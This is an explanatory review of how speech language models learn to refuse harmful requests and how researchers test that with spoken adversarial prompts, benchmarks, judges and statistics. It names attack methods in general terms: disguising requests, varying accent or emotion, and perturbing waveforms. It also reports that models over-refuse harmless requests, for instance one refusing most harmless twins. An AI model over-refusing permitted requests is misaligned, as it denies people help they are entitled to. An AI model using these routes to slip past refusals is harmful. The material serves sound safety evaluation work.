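# Safety alignment of speech language models on adversarial spoken prompts

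## How speech language models take in a request and learn to refuse

A speech language model takes speech as input without first transcribing it, and answers in text or a synthetic voice. Papers also call such systems "audio language models" or "LALMs". Developers usually build one by taking a text language model, called the backbone, and attaching parts that let it accept sound. The backbone has usually already been through safety alignment, which is training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Most of that training used written text. Since 2024, researchers have been testing how far it carries over to speech, often by using software to read aloud written test sets such as AdvBench and PKU-SafeRLHF.

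### One question, from sound to answer

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain conjuring tricks, which stand in here for harmful content. A user asks aloud, "How does the vanishing coin trick work?" The question lasts about two seconds. We can count what happens next in Phi-4-Multimodal, a small model whose design Microsoft described in *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. At a typical 16,000 measurements a second, two seconds give 32,000 numbers. Software summarises every 10 milliseconds as a frame of 80 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band, which gives 200 frames. The audio encoder, a network that Microsoft had already trained on speech recognition, shortens these eightfold to 25 vectors of 1,024 numbers, each covering 80 milliseconds. The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each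 vector to 3,072 numbers, the width of the backbone's input. A minute of speech fills 750 input positions.

A typed question gets there by another road. Software splits it into fewer than a dozen tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token picks out one row of a table with 200,064 rows, again 3,072 numbers wide. From here on the backbone runs the same computation on both. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. In symbols, with $a$ for the recording, $H_t$ for the vectors of any accompanying text and $y$ for the answer:

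$$Z = f_{\text{enc}}(a), \qquad H_a = f_{\text{proj}}(Z), \qquad P(y \mid a, t) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid H_a, H_t, y_{<i})$$

*A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the more common layout. The parts often come from different developers. *LLaSO* (2025), for instance, joins the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to a Llama model from Meta. The projector that joins the parts can be very small. The one in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) has about 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers), or 0.45% as many as the backbone.

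The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, with no separate component for refusing. It produces "Sorry, I can't explain that" when the backbone gives a high probability to the opening words. Whether it reveals the conjuror's secret therefore depends on how the 25 vectors affect those probabilities.

### Cascades and discrete tokens

A cascade avoids the problem by first transcribing the speech with a separate program. A text model then answers the transcript, and text-to-speech software can read the answer aloud. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists three faults: the transcript drops tone and other information in the voice, running three programs in sequence is slow, and early mistakes carry through to later steps. The advantage for safety is that the text model receives the kind of input on which it learned to refuse.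 If the transcript is right, the model should treat the spoken coin question exactly as it treats the typed one. However, it cannot react to anything the transcript leaves out, such as signs that the speaker is a child.

Other developers turn speech into discrete tokens. A quantizer replaces each vector from the encoder with the index number of an entry in a fixed codebook. HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, gets its entries by clustering similar stretches of sound. EnCodec, an audio compressor, quantizes in several rounds, each encoding what the previous round left over. Developers can then add the index numbers to the backbone's vocabulary as new tokens. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of this approach, which adds 2,048 audio tokens to the text vocabulary and combines both kinds in one stream. The audio tokens have the same format as text tokens,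 but no written safety example contained them. Peng and colleagues also report that developers of discrete-token models typically skip the training stage in which a model learns from preferences between answers, and a text model learns much of its refusal behavior in that stage.

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, criticize safety evaluations for often grouping these designs together. The criticism is fair, because a harmful answer from a cascade may come from a transcription error, while the same answer from a model with a projector may mean that the request never triggered the model's refusal behavior.

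### How a text model learns to refuse

After its first training, a language model continues text, and it will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse in later training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, introduced the standard method, which starts with supervised examples. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. To teach a refusal this way, developers pair the coin question with a polite "no" and train the model to give each token of that "no" a higher probability.

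Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The language model, written $\pi_\theta$, then practised on 31,000 further prompts and shifted towards answers with higher scores. In its usual form the objective is

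$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a reference copy taken before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, training can push the model toward odd text that happens to score well.

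InstructGPT was trained mainly to follow instructions. Meta used the same methods to train Llama-2-Chat to avoid harmful answers. According to *Optimus* (2025), Meta used adversarial prompts paired with safe answers, a separate reward model for safety, and context distillation, in which the model writes answers under an instruction to be safe and then trains on those answers with the instruction removed.

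Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of answers, a preferred $y_w$ and a rejected $y_l$:

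$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For the coin question, $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ the explanation of the trick. Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the refusal becomes twice as likely as under the reference and the explanation half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update makes the refusal more likely and the explanation less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss still penalizes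 drift implicitly, through the reference model in the two ratios.

In the text training that gives a backbone its refusals, $x$ is a written prompt.

### Will the refusal carry over to speech?

The backbone learned to refuse the coin question when it received the question as rows from its text table. Will it also refuse when it receives the same question as 25 audio vectors, which need not match any row of that table and were not part of its safety training?

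There are decent reasons to expect a text model's refusals to carry over to spoken requests. The speech model keeps the weights that produce them, and in some models those weights are unchanged. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe that trains only the projector. If the projector maps spoken words close to the representations of written ones, the rest of the computation should give much the same result. Some developers train for this directly. *Model Card for Ultravox*, on an open speech model, describes freezing the encoder and backbone and training only the adapter between them, so that the model's output scores match those of the text backbone. A perfect match would preserve the refusals. However, the training data were speech-recognition and translation sets, so a match on harmful requests would have to come from generalisation.

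Alignment training generalises to some degree. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This is encouraging, but the behaviour that generalised was following instructions. If compliance carries over to a new kind of input more easily than refusal does, the model will understand spoken requests but grant too many of them.

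Microsoft's report describes a first stage of speech training in which the encoder and projector learned to support transcription on about two million hours of speech while the backbone stayed frozen. After that stage, the model could only transcribe speech, although the unchanged backbone would still have followed typed instructions. Audio vectors can therefore carry words accurately without triggering the behaviour that the same words trigger in writing, including refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) attributes a related weakness in one model to a projector that packs audio into a narrow region far from the boundary between refusing and answering that the backbone learned from text.

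The backbone may also change after its safety training. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes a common two-phase recipe for speech recognition in which the projector is trained first and the backbone is then adapted with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of additional ones. Phi-4-Multimodal still adds 460 million weights for speech to a backbone of 3.8 billion. *Granite-speech* (2025), which describes an IBM model of this kind, points out that text mode switches the additional weights off, "essentially preserving all the text LLM capabilities and safety". This assurance applies only to typed requests, because speech mode switches the weights on.

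Microsoft converted its written safety data to speech with text-to-speech software and trained on the audio, rather than relying on text safety training to carry over to spoken prompts. In its tests, 3.25% of answers to spoken prompts contained harmful content, compared with 4% for typed prompts. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it what text training alone would have achieved. Microsoft acknowledges that it did not train against attacks specific to audio.

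### Plain, disguised and altered requests

An adversarial spoken prompt is a spoken request meant to draw out harmful content. The term covers three different cases. In the first, the user asks how the coin trick works in an ordinary voice. This is the cleanest test of whether refusals learned from text carry over to speech, since only the channel has changed. Aloufi and colleagues built such a test from 1,400 written prompts in 14 categories of harm, all spoken in one synthetic voice, a neutral American woman's.

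The user may instead disguise the request. One way is to change the wording, for example by wrapping the question in a story. This works on text models too, so a failure here may have nothing to do with sound. Another way, which has no written counterpart, is to keep the words and change the accent, emotion or manner of speaking. To test whether delivery matters, Aloufi and colleagues made 48 versions of each prompt in a separate set, keeping the words the same and varying the speaker, accent, emotion and emotional intensity. For both models they tested, the severity of the answers differed between some accents and between some emotions.

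Finally, someone may alter the recording itself. An algorithm computes small changes to the waveform that a listener may barely notice but that shift the encoder's output vectors. Aloufi and colleagues tried two standard methods on Qwen2-Audio, a speech model from Alibaba. The model's answers got shorter on average but kept most of their meaning. The researchers designed these changes only to disrupt the model, so the result is weak evidence about changes tuned to produce a harmful answer.

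### Three rates

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. These need not add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand, change the subject or say something harmless. Take 100 forbidden questions about conjuring, typed and then spoken, and suppose that the model misheard 20 of the spoken ones:

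| | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, misheard ones left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Declined | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Secret revealed | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 15% | 18.75% |

Across all questions, speech lowers the model's refusal rate by 15 percentage points. When misheard questions are excluded, speech leaves the refusal rate unchanged but nearly doubles the attack success rate. Both counts are correct, but a paper that reports only one of these figures can mislead readers. For example, a model that couldn't understand speech at all would have an attack success rate of 0%.

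Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. If a model declines 6 of 50 harmless questions about coin collecting, its over-refusal rate is 12%. This rate matters because a model can refuse every harmful request simply by declining everything. On XSTest, a written test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process, Phi-4-Multimodal declined 92% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones.

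Aloufi and colleagues count only requests that the model understood. On their plain spoken prompts, Phi-4-Multimodal declined about 50%, gave harmful answers to about 10% and answered the remaining 40% or so harmlessly. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 46%, 11% and 42%. The difference between that 50% and the 92% on XSTest can't be attributed to speech, because the prompts are not the same. On controversial topics, for instance, Phi-4-Multimodal declined only 10% of the requests but answered 88% harmlessly, so the low refusal rate there does not indicate a safety failure. Their direct comparison of typed and spoken input is more relevant. By their measure, safety was 22% worse with speech for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio, in relative terms. They tested two models of the same general design with a single synthetic voice, and labeled the answers using a language model that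 agreed with human raters about 85% of the time.

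## AdvBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, and how written test sets become spoken ones

According to the survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), the usual way to make a spoken test set is to have software read a written one aloud. This is cheap and gives every spoken request a typed version with the same wording. The spoken test also has the weaknesses of the written one, which are considerable for AdvBench, a popular choice whose makers designed it for another purpose.

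### AdvBench

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to measure an attack on text models. They wanted a single string of characters that would make a model comply with as many harmful requests as possible, so they needed a long list of requests that models normally decline. They report 500 instructions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) count 520, the usual figure, in *SARSteer*, a study of ways to strengthen refusals in speech language models.

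Zou and colleagues note that most safety-trained models, open and proprietary, refuse these instructions when asked directly, so their work started from a high refusal rate. Reading the instructions aloud, with no attack string, tests whether switching from text to speech is enough to make models comply with requests they refuse fairly reliably in text.

They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction. Someone has to judge that for every answer, so later studies often use a quicker test, in which software searches each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

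Many of the list's instructions are also rewordings of the same few requests, so some researchers prefer a subset, often of 50 prompts, that leaves out the near-duplicates.

### Low attack success on AdvBench is weak evidence

Lin and colleagues read AdvBench aloud with OpenAI's text-to-speech software and ran it alongside three other spoken sets. Figstep supplied 250 questions that an earlier team had used on vision models, SORRY-Bench supplied 440 instructions on 44 topics, and AJailBench supplied 200 recordings made to get past refusals. A model judge labelled the answers. These are the attack success rates, in percent, before the researchers added any defence:

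| Spoken set | Qwen2-Audio, base version | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | MiDashengLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 51.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Figstep | 62.8 | 51.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 49.8 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| AJailBench | 43.0 | 48.8 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

The same judge labelled almost none of Qwen2-Audio's answers on AdvBench harmful, but half of its answers on Figstep, so testing on AdvBench alone would make the model seem safer than it is.

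Lin and colleagues explain the low AdvBench figures by noting that developers widely use its questions as examples in safety training. The first two columns fit that explanation. Attack success on AdvBench falls from 51% for the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which has not been trained to follow instructions, to 3% for the version that has. On Figstep, it falls only from 63% to 52%. This isn't proof, since AdvBench requests may be easier to recognise as harmful. Under either explanation, a good result on AdvBench is weak evidence of how a model will handle requests that look different.

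The set is also poorly suited to detecting anything that weakens refusals only somewhat. Lin and colleagues tested 200 AdvBench recordings from another benchmark, 50 in each of four versions. They counted no successes with an altered accent, none with added emphasis, two with laughter and one with the original voice, and concluded that such features of speech matter little to safety. That conclusion is too strong, because no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Aloufi and colleagues found differences between accents using different prompts.

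There is also the question of what a model with 0% attack success is doing. For each harmful request, Lin and colleagues had a language model write a harmless twin with similar wording. (For our forbidden coin question, a twin might be "Where can I buy a coin for the vanishing coin trick?") They then computed a balanced refusal rate from the refusal rates on the harmful and harmless requests:

$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{RR}_{\text{harm}} + (1 - \text{RR}_{\text{safe}})\right]$$

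Kimi-Audio gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, but its balanced rate was only 60.8%. This implies that its refusal rate was 21.5 percentage points higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones. If it refused every harmful request, it also refused about 78% of the harmless counterparts.

A bad result on AdvBench is still informative. Almost every text model refuses its prompts, so a speech model that complies with half of them has a serious safety problem.

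### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF is a much larger resource, built mainly for training. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Language models wrote most of the prompts, including 63.6% from a version of Llama that the team had tuned to follow instructions. The team gave this model guidelines for each category of harm, asked for prompts ranging from minor to severe, and then had it add context so that the prompts would not all be short and alike. Three smaller models wrote the answers.

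A team of 28 annotators, working together with AI, labelled each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned unsafe pairs to 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, privacy violation and animal abuse. The categories overlap somewhat: the correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55. Annotators also chose among three levels of severity:

- Minor harm has a short-lived effect on individuals, who recover without outside help.
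- Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law. It may hurt individuals badly or groups to a limited extent, and it calls for government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair.

PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels apply to a question and its answer together. If someone asks a harmful question and the model declines to answer, the pair is labeled safe. So a researcher can't pick out harmless requests by selecting the pairs labeled "safe".

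The dataset also contains 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. If answer A explains the coin trick clearly and answer B declines, an annotator can mark A as more helpful and B as less harmful. If annotators could give only one overall preference, they would have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators would weigh them differently.

Ji and colleagues trained three models both with separate labels and with a single preference label. With separate labels, their Llama-2-based model gave the less harmful answer in 94.0% of comparisons with its untrained version, against 88.6% with a single preference. It gave the more helpful answer in 87.4% of comparisons, against 84.3%. For the oldest of the three models, the difference in harmlessness was only 0.4 percentage points. The training algorithm changed along with the labels, so we can't attribute the differences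 to the labels alone.

An AdvBench entry, by contrast, gives a tester an instruction but no judged answers to train a model on, so the tester must get a new answer from each model and decide whether it is harmful. A PKU-SafeRLHF comparison already contains answers and judgments of them, which preference training needs. Testers can also use its prompts, provided that the developer of the model under test did not train on them.

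### Maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm

The separate labels feed a training method that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced. They train two models to score answers. The reward model $r(x,y)$ learns from the helpfulness comparisons, in the way described for InstructGPT. The cost model $c(x,y)$ learns from the harmlessness comparisons, and its loss has an extra part that uses the safe and unsafe labels:

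$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(x,y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. This pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Comparisons alone could not fix the boundary at zero, because they only indicate which of two answers is worse.

Dai and colleagues would ideally have required a cost of zero or less for every possible answer. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they put the limit on the average:

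$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian form turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost exceeds the limit, giving harm more weight, and lowers $\lambda$ when the cost is well below the limit.

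Take three possible answers to the coin question, with scores invented for illustration:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | $r - \lambda c$ at $\lambda=0$ | at $\lambda=1$ | at $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the trick | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −13 |
| Declines, but tells the history of the trick | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Declines curtly | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

With no penalty, explaining the trick scores highest, and with a moderate penalty, declining and offering a harmless alternative does. With a very heavy penalty, a curt refusal scores highest, even though declining with the offer of an alternative was already harmless. Dai and colleagues adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training partly to avoid this outcome.

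A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit with $d=0$ even though one answer in ten is harmful. Setting $d=0.5$ would rule this out. Later methods tighten the limit in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

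### What a spoken PKU-SafeRLHF would take

We know of no confirmed study that trains or tests a speech language model on PKU-SafeRLHF, under that name or as "PKUSafe". A spoken version would be feasible, though.

For training, a developer would need to record only the prompts. In the preference loss from the previous section, $x$ would become a recording, and the two written answers could stay as they are. At ten seconds each, 44,600 prompts would come to about 124 hours of audio. The prompts with added context may run longer, and some might sound odd, because people don't usually pad out a spoken question the way a language model does. The answers would also need revising if the model is to speak them, since a long numbered list works better on a screen.

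*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) used a 30,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 27,000 items for training and 3,000 for testing. The study generated two text answers for each distinct test prompt and scored them with published reward and cost models. A speech study could do the same with typed and spoken versions of each prompt to measure whether speech changes helpfulness as well as harm.

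The main gain would be results by severity. If speech raised attack success by five percentage points, the increase would be much more worrying with severe additional harmful answers than with only minor ones, but AdvBench has no labels to distinguish them. The severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF describe answers by older text models, so someone would have to grade the new answers. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that could help, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm.

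Sample size would limit how finely the results could be broken down. Nineteen harm categories and three severity levels make 57 combinations, so testing 50 prompts in each would take 2,850 prompts. Even then, if a model declined 45 of the 50 prompts in one combination, the 95% interval for its refusal rate would run from about 79% to 96%. It would be better to pool the categories and compare the three severity levels, with 950 prompts in each.

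### From a written prompt to a recording

The conversion starts with choosing prompts, because some written requests make no sense aloud. For a training set unrelated to safety, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, dropped prompts that were too long, depended on something visual, involved heavy mathematics or would sound unnatural. In a safety test set, dropping awkward prompts can change the mix of harms, for example if most of them are about computer crime and are awkward because they contain code.

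Researchers can instead rewrite these prompts. For example, "Explain the trick at the link below in 3 steps" could become "Explain the vanishing coin trick in three steps". They must then use the new wording in the typed condition too, because otherwise a difference between typed and spoken results might come from the rewriting.

The written prompts are then synthesized as speech. Using one neutral voice keeps vocal differences from affecting the comparison, but the result then holds only for that voice. Liu and Liu made four synthetic recordings of each instruction, varying the speaker, accent, emotion, speed, background noise and hesitations. This is closer to real use, but not as close as recording people, which a few later studies have done.

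The researcher should then transcribe the recordings with a speech recogniser and compare the result with the original text. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. If the recogniser transcribes "coin" as "corn" in "How does the vanishing coin trick work?", the word error rate is one in seven, or 14%, but the request has changed completely. In a set of a thousand questions, that mistake would barely change the average. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) found that errors were more common in the unsafe turns of synthetic conversations, where they matter most. The large version of Whisper got 1.45% of words wrong in safe turns and 1.95% in unsafe ones, and a smaller version got 3.01% and 5.27% wrong.

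A clean transcript shows that the recording is intelligible, but the speech language model under test may still misunderstand it. The model's comprehension therefore needs a separate check, such as the one Aloufi and colleagues ran.

Matched text and audio tests are hard to run because speech models often receive typed instructions along with the recording. Lin and colleagues, for example, always added a typed line asking for detailed steps, which may encourage compliance. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with three conditions: the question typed alone, the question typed inside the accompanying instruction, and the question played as audio with that instruction. If a model refused 90, 80 and 70 of 100 questions in these conditions, ten of the twenty lost refusals would come from adding the instruction, and only the other ten could be attributed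 to speech.

The result also depends on how many times a study asks each question. Yang and colleagues asked each question five times and counted it as answered if at least one answer was harmful. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a harmful answer, about 23% of questions will count as answered. Asking repeatedly is a reasonable way to measure what a persistent user could get, but the result isn't comparable with one from a study that asked each question once.

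### Refusal phrases and model judges

Phrase matching is fast, free and easy to repeat, but it misclassifies some answers. The list that Lin and colleagues used to compute refusal rates contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "avoid", "As an", "It's important to note" and "Hello!". The method would count an answer that explains the coin trick and adds "avoid showing your left palm" as a refusal, and it would miss a real refusal such as "A magician never tells".

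Lin and colleagues measured attack success with a model judge, which evaluates the whole answer. The judge was a small language model that other researchers had trained on human decisions about which answers comply with unsafe requests. For Qwen2-Audio on the 250 harmful Figstep questions, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 62.0% and the judge gave an attack success rate of 51.6%. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 34 answers must have been counted both as refusals and as harmful.

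Who was right? Lin and colleagues had people label 500 answers from five models, without knowing which model had produced an answer or what the judge had decided:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge and the human raters agreed on 90.8% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. The judge missed three harmful answers and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. In all 43, the model had declined and then added related but harmless material, such as why the request was dangerous. So at least some of the 34 contradictory answers were probably refusals. In this sample, the judge rated 45% of answers unsafe, while the human raters rated 37% unsafe.

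Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds. That is roughly right for this sample, although the judge missed three unsafe answers. But we can't correct other results by the same amount. The judge flagged 14% of the answers that people considered safe, yet on spoken AdvBench it flagged only 2.9% of all Qwen2-Audio's answers and none of Kimi-Audio's. Its false alarm rate evidently depends on how a model words its refusals, which is a problem for comparisons between text and speech if the model explains its refusals at greater length in one of them.

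Researchers should use a model judge, have people check a sample from each condition, and publish the answers. Phrase matching is still useful for spotting changes in wording, but it shouldn't be the basis for a claim about safety.

### Can audio models judge speech?

A text judge is enough to evaluate a speech model's written answers. If the model answers aloud, the researcher must either transcribe the answer or use a judge that accepts audio.

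Ivry and Watanabe tested judges that listen to audio on 24,000 synthetic conversations. They began with 100 safe ones, had GPT-4o rewrite a single turn to be unsafe, and synthesised the new turn in an imitation of the original speaker's voice. The changes covered eight categories and five levels of severity. Five people checked a sample of 160 conversations. On average, they recognised 97% of the unsafe conversations and 90% of those at the mildest level, but they also flagged 15% of the safe ones.

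Each judge scored a conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe computed how far the average score fell from the safe conversations to each level of severity, and called the smallest of these five drops the sensitivity. They also measured how many of the ten possible pairs of levels a judge put in the right order. With exact transcripts, the main results were:

| Judge | Best input for sensitivity | Sensitivity | Best ordering of severity, any input |
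|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | Transcript | 0.457 | 94% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and transcript | 0.280 | 82% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and transcript | 0.231 | 80% |
| MERaLiON-2 | Audio | 0.23 | 94% |

The text model, which received no audio, was the most sensitive, but it had a perfect transcript, which nobody has in practice. With Whisper transcripts, its sensitivity fell to between 0.28 and 0.29, about the same as the best judge that used audio. Whisper got fewer than 6% of words wrong, so a few errors in important places were enough to hide much of the harm.

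Audio helped some judges but not others. When Qwen2-Audio was given audio as well as the transcript, it ordered 80% of pairs correctly by severity, up from 67%, but its sensitivity hardly changed. Audio Flamingo 3 was much less sensitive with audio alone, at 0.154. The judge's instructions mattered at least as much, since changing them could shift sensitivity by up to 0.4. In a separate comparison of six judges that accept audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 had negative sensitivity with every type of input. For at least one level of severity, it rated unsafe conversations as safer on average than safe ones.

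This test is about identifying unsafe remarks in a conversation, a slightly different task from deciding whether an answer complies with a harmful request. But *AudioGuard* (2026) reports a similar result. When it tested models as safety filters on sound alone, OpenAI's GPT-Audio was right on 28.9% of the speech items. For now, researchers should judge the model's own written answer wherever one exists.

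### Counting errors, and counting them in pairs

Suppose a model declines 510 of AdvBench's 520 requests. The refusal rate is 98.1%, but another 520 requests of the same kind would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it behaves well for rates near 100%. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of requests and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

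$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives an interval of about 96.5% to 99.0%. The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but in AdvBench they aren't. If the 520 requests were 130 different ones, each in four wordings that always got the same result, the interval would widen to about 94.0% to 99.4%. Ivry and Watanabe had a more extreme case, with 24,000 conversations made from 100 originals. They computed their intervals by resampling the originals, which keeps all the variants of a conversation together.

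Now suppose that the same model declines 500 of the 520 requests when it hears them. The spoken interval runs from 94.1% to 97.5%, which overlaps with the typed one. It would be easy to conclude that speech made no clear difference. But the requests are the same in both conditions, so we can look at what happened to each one. Here are two ways to arrive at the same totals:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
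| Declined both times | 500 | 490 |
| Declined typed, answered spoken | 10 | 20 |
| Answered typed, declined spoken | 0 | 10 |
| Answered both times | 10 | 0 |

Requests with the same outcome both times don't show which channel is safer. If the channel made no difference, each of the others would be equally likely to go either way. In case A, all ten were refused only in writing, and chance would produce a split that one-sided about 0.2% of the time. In case B, 20 were refused only in writing and 10 only in speech, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Both cases have the same written and spoken refusal rates, but only case A is strong evidence that speech weakened the refusals. If a paper reports only the two rates, readers can't tell these cases apart.

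The outcome of some requests will also change because models generate text partly at random. When Lin and colleagues ran spoken AdvBench on Qwen2-Audio five times with different random seeds, the number of harmful answers ranged from 15 to 20. A researcher should therefore also repeat the typed condition, changing only the random seed, and count how many outcomes change.

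## The first comparisons of written and spoken requests, 2024

Within a few months of each other in 2024, three teams tested whether models refuse harmful spoken requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o refused them about as reliably as written ones. Researchers in Singapore found that some open models refused nearly every written request but only a minority of spoken ones. A team at Monash University in Australia found that four open models gave harmful answers to an average of 69% of spoken questions. The models differ, but much of the disagreement between these results comes from how the teams posed the requests and counted the responses.

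### One network for text and sound

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, describes a single network trained end to end on text, images and sound, instead of a backbone with audio parts attached. OpenAI took written safety tests that it already had, read the prompts aloud with its own text-to-speech system, and played the recordings to the model. A rule-based classifier then scored a transcript of each spoken answer. OpenAI published two conflicting sets of figures:

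| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Answers not unsafe (main text of the PDF) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Answers not unsafe (appendix and web version) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests not refused (main text of the PDF) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Harmless requests not refused (appendix and web version) | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Unsafe answers rise from 5% to 7% when the requests are spoken, according to the main text, but fall from 1% to roughly none according to the figures OpenAI uses on the web. The gap is small either way, so OpenAI's conclusion that refusals transfer well doesn't depend on which set is right. None of the six severe categories in the appendix, such as instructions for self-harm, scores worse in speech. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, so we can't tell whether a gap of two points is more than chance. The over-refusal rate for spoken requests is also unclear, given as either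 18% or 9%.

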